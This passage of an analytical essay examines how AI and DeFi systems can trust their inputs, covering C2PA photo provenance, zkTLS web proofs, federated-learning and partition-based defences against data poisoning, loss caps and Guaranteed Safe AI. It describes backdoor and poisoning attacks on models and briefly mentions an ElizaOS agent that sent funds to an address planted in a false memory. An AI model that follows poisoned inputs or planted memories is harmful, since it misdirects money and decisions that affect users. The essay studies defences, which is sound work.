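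Editing software can add its own manifest that refers to the earlier one. A program called a validator checks the photo by recomputing the hash, verifying the signature and checking whether the signing key's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

Changing a single pixel breaks the match with the hash, but so does harmless recompression by a website. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that this pushes people towards looser links between record and image, such as watermarks, which are easier to attack. C2PA also does not stop anyone from deleting the record, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

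The specification describes the records as signals to help a person judge an image. C2PA (2025) adds that the records show only that the provenance information is well formed, unaltered and signed by somebody on a known list, not that it is true. When an AI system reads thousands of images, nobody looks at each one, so its developers must turn the signals into a fixed rule about which signers to accept.

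### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added the standard to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. In its launch notice, Nikon (2025) told users that they could "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera."

About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack got his Z6III to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. Later in September he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and then emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch.

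Revocation takes effect only where a device or program checks for it. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, a camera that hasn't connected to Nikon's cloud service still displays a revoked certificate as valid. PetaPixel reports that such a camera could keep signing photos. The validators could have caught this, but by default they didn't check for revocation. When Horshack made them check, his images failed.

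The problem continued after the news coverage ended. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Adobe tool still accepted the signature on an AI image from a Z6III, while another validator, Verifieddit, rejected it. Neither tool showed the revocation, which the paper dates to November, although Nikon's email went out in September. C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy.

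They also found that they could replace the trusted timestamp on a photo without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location outside the signed part of the file, so they could change that too. An image from a pilot project in Arizona passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

C2PA presents its certification programme as assurance that products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine their code. Their objection seems right, since both of the tools that disagreed about the Nikon image had passed certification. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, but addressed none of their remaining concerns in version 2.4, from April.

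Horshack exploited a fault in the camera's program, which better firmware could fix. But if somebody photographs a false picture on a screen, the picture is still false even though the camera works properly and its record is accurate. Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. Even if this always works, it would not catch a staged scene, because that is also three-dimensional.

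Better hardware would make the signature itself more trustworthy. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance and recommend building secure hardware into the device. Since version 2.3, C2PA has enforced security levels for signing certificates, so validators can treat weakly protected cameras differently. But even researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true."

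### Proving what a website said

AI systems also take figures from websites, most of which don't sign their responses in a form that others can check. Browsers use a protocol called TLS to confirm which website they have reached and to detect changes to the data in transit, but TLS doesn't let a visitor prove to anyone else what the website sent.

This is because the website and the visitor share the same secret key for the session. A visitor who receives a message with a valid authentication code knows that the website wrote it, because they didn't write it themselves, but an outsider can't tell which of the two wrote it. A loan applicant could therefore take a genuine page from an employer's payroll site, change 30,000 to 90,000 and compute a valid code for the altered page.

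An early solution, Town Crier, runs a program on a secure chip that fetches the page and signs its contents with a key the applicant never sees. The lender then has to trust the chip, and researchers have broken such chips.

Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, removed the need for special hardware. Their method divides the visitor's secret key between the prover (the applicant) and the verifier (the lender):

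session key = prover's share + verifier's share

The prover and verifier run the connection together without revealing their shares of the key to each other, and the connection looks to the website like one from an ordinary visitor. The verifier hands over its share only after the prover has received the website's response and committed to it. The prover can then read and check everything, but it can no longer forge a response because it had to commit before it had the whole key.

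An applicant who doesn't want to show the lender the whole page can use DECO to reveal one line, or to prove a statement such as "the income is above 80,000" without revealing the figure. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this also lets applicants cheat by revealing text out of context. If the payroll page lists an income of 30,000 and a pension fund of 90,000, an applicant could reveal only the "90,000" and claim it as income. DECO therefore also proves where in the page's structure the revealed text appears.

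In their tests over a long-distance connection, the shared handshake took 2.85 seconds and the query 2.52 seconds. The zero-knowledge proofs for their three applications took 3 to 13 seconds. The whole process is fast enough for a loan application but slow for a price that changes every second.

These systems are now often called zkTLS. The oldest, TLSNotary, dates from 2013, according to the project's own history (TLSNotary, 2025). In its early version, the party that vouched for the data could also see it. In the current version, a notary takes part in the connection without seeing the contents and signs a statement that others can check later.

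This is convenient for smart contracts, which can't take part in a live web connection. But TLSNotary (2026) points out in a June post that a notary is "just a verifier you didn't run yourself", and that everyone who relies on the signed statement has to trust the notary. A notary and prover who collude could forge a page, since together they hold the whole key.

A newer design sends the encrypted traffic through the verifier, so the two sides don't have to compute the session key jointly. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists this proxy mode as simpler and faster but with more trust assumptions. For example, the verifier has to trust the network, because somebody who controls its route to the website could redirect the connection to a fake server (TLSNotary, 2026). TLSNotary's software has not reached version 1.0, and work on full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, is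 paused.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies these web proofs to AI agents, so that an agent's operator can prove that a response came from a particular outside service. The proofs could supply the authenticated answers that some of the theory of oracle-aided computation requires, without the source having to sign anything.

The website itself can still publish false data. DECO's formal security definition excludes this case: "We assume an honest server, so R is the ground truth", where R is the website's response. That assumption is reasonable for a cryptographic proof, but it means that a web proof of the altered war map that Polymarket used would have been valid, because the map was on the institute's website.

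The lender also needs a list of employers and payroll companies whose websites it trusts, much as C2PA needs a list of authorities. TLS shows that a server controls a domain name, but anybody can register one. An applicant could set up their own payroll site, post a false income on it, and produce a valid proof of what the site said.

### Checking updates that nobody can see

A false training example is harder to catch when the developer never sees the data. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data. Each sends a server a list of changes to the model's weights, called an update, and the server combines the updates. To protect privacy, participants often mask their updates so that the server learns only the total, but this also hides any malicious update.

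*RoFL* (2021) makes each participant attach a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden update is no larger than a bound, B, which the server sets. For an update with entries u₁, u₂ and so on, one version of the rule is

√(u₁² + u₂² + …) ≤ B

The server can estimate a sensible B from an update it computes on public data or from the median of the participants' updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, but the time needed to produce and check it grows linearly with that number.

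A limit on the size of each update stops one participant from overwhelming everybody else with an enormous update, but it doesn't restrict what the update does. Suppose the server sets the limit at 5 and an honest update is (3, 4), which has a size of 5. The update (−3, −4) pushes the model in the opposite direction, but it also passes because it has the same size.

Small harmful updates can also add up. If the server averages updates from 100 participants and ten of them collude, they can move the average by up to a tenth of B in each round. Over 50 rounds, they could move the model by up to five times B if honest participants don't push it back. Harvest Finance's 3% check had the same weakness, since it limited each step but not the total.

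*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check the server chooses, and removes failing updates without revealing them. In one test with 100 participants and 10% poisoning, a model trained on MNIST's handwritten digits reached the same accuracy as one trained without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds. The result is encouraging, but it applies only to particular attacks on an easy task, and the server still has to think of the right check.

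A better check might test direction as well as size. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) compares each participant's model with one that the server trained on its own clean data, and requires a proof that the two are similar in both respects. A direction test would reject (−3, −4), but it would probably accept (4, 3) even from a dishonest participant, because its cosine similarity to (3, 4) is 0.96 out of a possible 1. Backdoors are particularly hard to catch because the server's clean data may contain no examples of the trigger.

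The server also needs enough clean data to train a useful reference model, and an operator with that much data has less reason to seek contributions from strangers.

### Training by partition and vote

Developers who expect some poisoned examples to enter the training data can train several sub-models and limit how many of them each bad example reaches. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and has the sub-models vote on the answer. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and can change only one vote.

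In an invented example, 901 sub-models classify a photo. Of these, 601 vote for "ship" and 300 for "truck". An attacker who adds poisoned examples can at best turn one ship vote into a truck vote with each:

| Poisoned examples added | Votes for ship | Votes for truck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 601 | 300 | Ship |
| 150 | 451 | 450 | Ship |
| 151 | 450 | 451 | Truck |

The certificate for this photo is therefore 150. In general, it is half the gap between the top two answers, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. It holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, so nobody has to anticipate the attack. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part, so a certificate of 150 covers 75 altered examples.

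*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

How much protection this gives depends heavily on the task. These are the numbers of added or deleted images that Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images:

| Task | Approximate training images | Changes withstood | Share of the training set |
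|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Over 500 | 0.8% |
| German traffic signs | 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 9 | 0.02% |

The method lowers accuracy because each sub-model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who change only the labels, in which every sub-model can learn from all the images but only some of the labels. On the handwritten digits, it withstood over 600 false labels with an accuracy of just over 93%. Ordinary classifiers get more than 99% right, so the defence lowered accuracy by about six percentage points even on a very easy task.

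Using more sub-models allows a larger certificate but leaves each with less training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to make accurate predictions, no method can tolerate more than roughly N ÷ n poisoned ones in a training set of N. With 50,000 photographs and a learner that needs 1,000, partitioning gives 50 sub-models, which could withstand at most 25 poisoned examples even if they all agreed. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several sub-models according to a fixed pattern.

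All of these results are from 2020 to 2023 and concern classifiers. Large language models would be much harder. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, and certifying an answer against 250 additions requires at least 500 sub-models, even if the vote is unanimous. The largest training set in their study had 260 billion tokens. Splitting it among 500 sub-models would give each one 520 million tokens, less than a twentieth of what their smallest model received.

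### Limits on what one false input can do

A lender can also change what happens after the model gives its answer. Support for such measures comes mostly from DeFi's experience and simple arithmetic, not from trials with AI systems.

**Independent sources.** Zhang and colleagues suggest that a smart contract could query several oracles and require a majority to agree. This protects against a dishonest oracle, but not against a mistake on a website they all read. A lender would do better to compare different records of the same income, such as a payslip, bank deposits and a tax return. If each had a 5% chance of being falsely high, and the errors were independent, all three would be too high in one case in 8,000. But an employer's payroll system may feed both the payslip and the tax return, so one false entry there would corrupt two of the three records.

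**Delays.** Many AI decisions, such as mortgage approvals, could wait a day with little harm, whereas even an hour's delay makes a price feed dangerously out of date. The delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the error in that time. It would work well for the war map or Wikipedia, where people soon correct false edits, but it would not help with a false income that only the applicant knows about.

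**Limits on size.** A lender could let its model approve only small loans automatically. That isn't enough alone, because an applicant with many identities can take many small loans. The lender also needs a ceiling on the total:

largest loss = daily ceiling × days until somebody notices

If a lender lets at most $1 million leave each day and a fraud takes three days to spot, it can lose at most $3 million, however convincing the false data is. The limit has to cover every way money can leave. Moonwell's cap on deposits had a similar gap because it didn't cover plain transfers. The same approach suits agents that handle money. A list of approved recipients could have stopped the ElizaOS agent from sending funds to an address it had found in a false memory, as long as the agent couldn't edit the list.

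**Human review.** People can't check every input, so a program usually chooses which ones they review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications contain a false income, and a plausibility check flags 90 of those along with 5% of the honest ones. Staff must review 585 applications to find the 90, and they never see the other ten false ones.

Reviewers also need information that the model didn't have. A reviewer who reads the same forged payslip will probably reach the same conclusion, but one who phones the employer, on a number that didn't come from the applicant, may learn something new. Attackers can also deceive reviewers, as they did Drift's signers. Young and colleagues have a related worry that people may rely too heavily on weak evidence of a photo's provenance. They suggest that public tools might show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators.

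### What each defence establishes

| Defence | Who supplied the data? | Is it unaltered? | Is it plausible? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | Yes, if the signing key and device are secure | Yes, for the parts the signature covers | No | No |
| Town Crier | Yes, it identifies the website | Yes, if the chip is secure | No | No |
| DECO, TLSNotary | Yes, it identifies the website | Yes, if the verifier or notary is honest | No | No |
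| RoFL | No | No | Only in size | No |
| EIFFeL | No | No | Only by the server's chosen checks | No |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | No | No | No | No |
| Independent sources | Only if each is authenticated | Only if each is authenticated | Yes, if they agree | Good evidence, if their errors are independent |
| Delay | No | No | No | Only if somebody investigates |
| Limit on size | No | No | No | No |
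| Human review | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Only with information from elsewhere |

Partition-and-vote and size limits may be the most dependable defences in the table, even though their rows contain only "no", because they don't require anybody to recognise false data. A developer who uses them has to estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker could add, or how long a fraud would go unnoticed, which is easier than judging whether a particular payslip is accurate.

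## How far does the comparison between price feeds and AI inputs hold?

A cap on losses protects a lender whether the false figure is a token price or a borrower's income. Other lessons from DeFi are harder to apply to AI systems, because attackers in DeFi usually distort prices by trading, while most AI systems take their data from documents, records and sensors.

### Two lenders

The table compares a DeFi lender with the lender from the false-income example, assuming that the second lender pays out approved loans automatically.

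| | DeFi lender | AI lender |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Trades on an exchange | An employer's payroll |
| Report | A price from an oracle | An income on a payslip |
| Verified program | A contract that every node runs | A credit model with a proof of each run |
| Automatic action | Pays out the loan | Pays out the loan |
| Attacker's gain | A loan worth more than the collateral | A loan too large for the applicant's real income |
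| Attacker's name | Usually unknown | Usually on the application |

In both cases the program carries the error through to the payment. A token price that is three times too high triples what a depositor can borrow, and a tripled income does the same for the loan applicant. A more complicated model's answer would be less proportional to the error. It might stay the same after a large error or reverse after a small one, and the proof would be valid either way.

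Automatic payment also leaves little time to object. Tectonic's markets were empty long before the validators stopped the chain. The comparison is weaker for mortgages, because a lender can hold the money for days, but verified AI is promoted partly as a way to remove such waits. Chainlink's *Verifiable Inference in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that DeFi services could use verified models to adjust collateral requirements "with mathematical certainty".

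Finally, both lenders are safe only if corrupting the data costs more than it earns. For an attacker who cares only about the average result, fraud pays if

(1 − q) × G > C + q × P

where G is the gain, C is the cost of corrupting the data, q is the chance that somebody catches the fraud in time, and P is the penalty. A failed flash loan attack costs a small fee and usually exposes nobody, so q × P is close to zero and only G and C matter. A loan applicant has more to lose. Suppose a forged payslip costs 1,000 and brings in an extra 180,000 that the applicant never repays. If the lender catches one forgery in five, the penalty has to exceed 715,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. If it catches four in five, 43,750 is enough. A lender that knows its customers' names can therefore get a lot of protection from better checks, even if forging a payslip stays cheap.

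DeFi developers have a different advantage. They can estimate C from the money in a pool and set their lending caps below it. Nobody publishes a similar figure for corrupting a payroll system or a hospital database.

### What doesn't carry over

AI has no direct equivalent of a flash loan. Altering a hospital record requires access more than capital, and a failed attempt may leave traces. The closest parallel is the Wikipedia edit timed to last until the next snapshot, but its author can't cancel the edit if the timing fails. This is only mildly reassuring, because Eisenberg couldn't cancel his purchases of MNGO either and his attack on Mango still worked.

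A manipulated price can also be an accurate record of real trades, whereas a medical record with the wrong blood type is simply false. The medical record is easier to correct because a second blood test would settle the question, but no test could establish what TONIC was really worth at 12:49 on 30 August. Caldarelli similarly notes that the outliers suppressed by time-weighted averages aren't necessarily wrong, and that the average isn't necessarily the asset's true value. Some AI data has the same difficulty. In the invented fairness audit, the lender misled by choosing which applications to include, although every one of them was genuine.

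DeFi's losses are public, so TRM and others can count them. A fraud against an AI lender could look like an ordinary default from outside, especially if the application is private. A low count of known incidents would therefore be much weaker evidence that attacks are rare in AI than in DeFi.

Poisoned training data is different again, because its effect can stay in a model after somebody corrects the source. An oracle's next update replaces a false price, although the bad loans remain. A hidden behaviour in a model can affect decisions until the developer finds it and retrains the model. If it made one decision in a thousand wrong, and the model made a thousand decisions a day, there would be 200 wrong decisions if it took 200 days to find. The experiments gave different results for how often poison survives later training. The comparison with price feeds holds better for the documents a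 model reads when it makes a decision than for the data it learned from.

Many AI inputs also have only one source. Several exchanges may trade the same token, so an oracle can take a median of their prices, but there is only one copy of a patient's scan from last Tuesday to begin with, and duplicates in five databases would not be independent evidence. The lender in the earlier example could usefully compare a payslip with a tax return, but these are different kinds of evidence, so somebody has to decide what to do when they disagree. Obscure tokens can have a similar shortage of independent sources because few exchanges trade them.

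A single source isn't always a weakness. Caldarelli gives the example of academic certificates signed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The signature can't prove that the contents are true, but the university is very unlikely to issue fake certificates of its own. It also decides who gets its degrees, so its record is almost the fact itself, whereas a patient's blood type doesn't depend on what a hospital writes down.

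### Does zkML remove the oracle problem?

Chainscore Labs' *Why zkML Makes AI Models Accountable* says that on-chain proof checking "eliminates the oracle problem for AI," but later acknowledges that a proof can't verify whether the input was accurate, and that this recreates the oracle problem.

The claim is right about part of the problem. Suppose a lending contract needs a risk score from a model that is too large to run on the blockchain. A proof stops the model's operator from making up the score. If the input is also fixed, such as to a borrower's past transactions on the same blockchain, the operator cannot influence the result, which is an improvement over an ordinary AI service.

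But an operator who supplies the input can choose one that produces the score they want. Even data already on the blockchain can lead to a wrong result from a model, as it did in Makina's accounting.

Chainlink similarly says in its definition that verifiable inference makes AI outputs "accurate and trustworthy", although the process it describes only proves that a certain model produced an output from a known input. Chainlink also sells oracles that supply the input data. *Why AI Needs Blockchain Oracles for Secure Automation* says that they give AI models "cryptographically verified data" and that this would reduce made-up answers. That could well help a model that would otherwise guess. But a customer who bought both services could still lose the money, even with a properly signed TONIC price and a valid proof of the model that used it.

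### Using AI as the oracle

Other researchers have tried using AI to judge the data before a contract relies on it. Caldarelli reviews several of these systems.

One approach looks for suspicious reports. A prototype that learned which sources to trust detected fraud with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for a conventional oracle. It wrongly rejected 4% of good data, compared with 12% in an older network. At that rate, it would still reject 400 of every 10,000 honest reports, and many of those rejections could come during a crash, as with circuit breakers.

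Another approach is to let a language model find the answer. Chainlink's researchers built a system around GPT-4 that searched the web and settled questions from Polymarket. It got about 89% of 1,660 test cases right and did best where official data was clear, such as sports results. GPT-4 is now very old, so the 89% is a poor guide to what current models could do.

A good model might have noticed that the altered war map was odd by comparing it with other reports from Myrnohrad, which an ordinary smart contract can't do. But the model would need permission to overrule the source named in the bet, and if it did so, people who lost money would want to know why.

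Several models can also vote on an answer. If three models are each wrong 11% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 3.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 11%. Caldarelli expects the errors to overlap, because many models learn from the same data and would probably invent the same answer where that data is thin. Voting can still help against dishonest operators. The C-LLM system improved accuracy by up to 17.7% when nearly 40% of its nodes were malicious or unreliable.

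Caldarelli concludes that AI can reduce the oracle problem but not solve it, because a model also depends on outside data and its answer may need another oracle to put it on the blockchain. This seems right, but the paper goes too far when it calls solving one black box with another "conceptually incoherent". Imperfect checkers can catch each other's mistakes if those mistakes differ, as the systems in the paper illustrate.

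### Proofs about the physical world

Some AI safety researchers want proofs to cover much more than a computation. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provable contracts", which extend smart contracts to physical machines. Secure hardware in a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check that an action met a formal rule before allowing it. They argue that even a superintelligent AI couldn't do what is provably impossible, and that evidence short of proof is too easy to fake.

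The hardware would still need accurate information about its surroundings. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a chip that runs AI only in permitted places and uses a satellite positioning module to determine its location. The rule is easy to state and check, but it gives no protection if the module reports the wrong location. Tegmark and Omohundro note that someone might hack a single video camera, and they list "provably valid sensors" among the problems for future research. They suggest comparing several sensors, which again would have to be independent.

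*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to that world model.

The new framework is more ambitious than zkML. For the AI lender, a guarantee might show that fewer than 5% of approved borrowers will default, given a model of how income affects repayment. That model could include the assumption that 2% of payslips are false. The guarantee would then allow for false inputs, as long as the real share was no higher than 2%.

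An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least exposes them to inspection. They also say the model should include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the system is provably safe according to the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

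(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

DeFi's history also suggests that attackers choose when to attack. A price feed that is accurate 99.9% of the time under normal conditions is little use to a lender if an attacker can choose when the errors occur. An estimate of ε from ordinary operation would have the same weakness, because it would have to hold when an opponent was looking for the model's mistakes.

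### Dickson's critique and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are not yet achievable. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the models that connect those symbols to the world are rough. The paper's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of past Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have cut failures only from about 50 in 100 missions to about 40.

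Dickson also argues that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. A proof that a new virus is harmless might require detailed measurements of a human body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues had accepted in a footnote that perfect physics couldn't establish whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and to allow for uncertainty. Dickson considers this far too important for a footnote. The comparison with price feeds supports him, since a missing or false fact about the starting conditions is an input fault.

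Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be cautious without being exact. It doesn't need to predict a machine's temperature if it can correctly establish that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Similarly, she suggests that a checker could reject any virus with a protein that would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

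Her argument answers much of the complaint about missing data, but it deals better with uncertainty than with deliberate tampering. If a machine must stay below 50 degrees and its sensor reads 40, accurate to within 5, then the machine is within its limit. If somebody has tampered with the sensor and the machine is at 60, the proof is still valid but the machine is too hot. A DeFi lender's collateral factor fails in the same way when the reported price is too far from the true one.

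Ammann also recommends a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model and switches to a safer backup when they disagree. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can reveal when it isn't. A monitor might still miss false data that looks normal, such as a slightly wrong temperature.

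Other replies concern what the guarantees are for. Martinez Suñe says the framework aims for measurable limits on the chance of harm, not a failure rate of zero. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro says that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. He focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. Another commenter in that discussion objects that even in software it would be extremely hard to prove that a program can't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

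### The state of these programmes in 2026

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann now directs the programme, which has changed course because AI improved faster than its founders expected. ARIA (2025) says it dropped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote in May 2026 that £18 million from that phase had gone into tools for modelling and proof. She also wrote that governments were less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

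The work is starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, sharing £22 million, that are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. This choice avoids many of Dickson's objections, because code is already in symbols and engineers can read all of it. Ammann had already said the approach was a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts the proposals for biology, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he broadly supports verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

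The programme also aims to move into energy, transport and medical devices, where it will need accurate data from outside the computer. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully. She plans tools to help them do this and monitors for incoming observations. She suggests that in scientific fields with uncertain causes and mixed evidence, such as epidemiology, researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.
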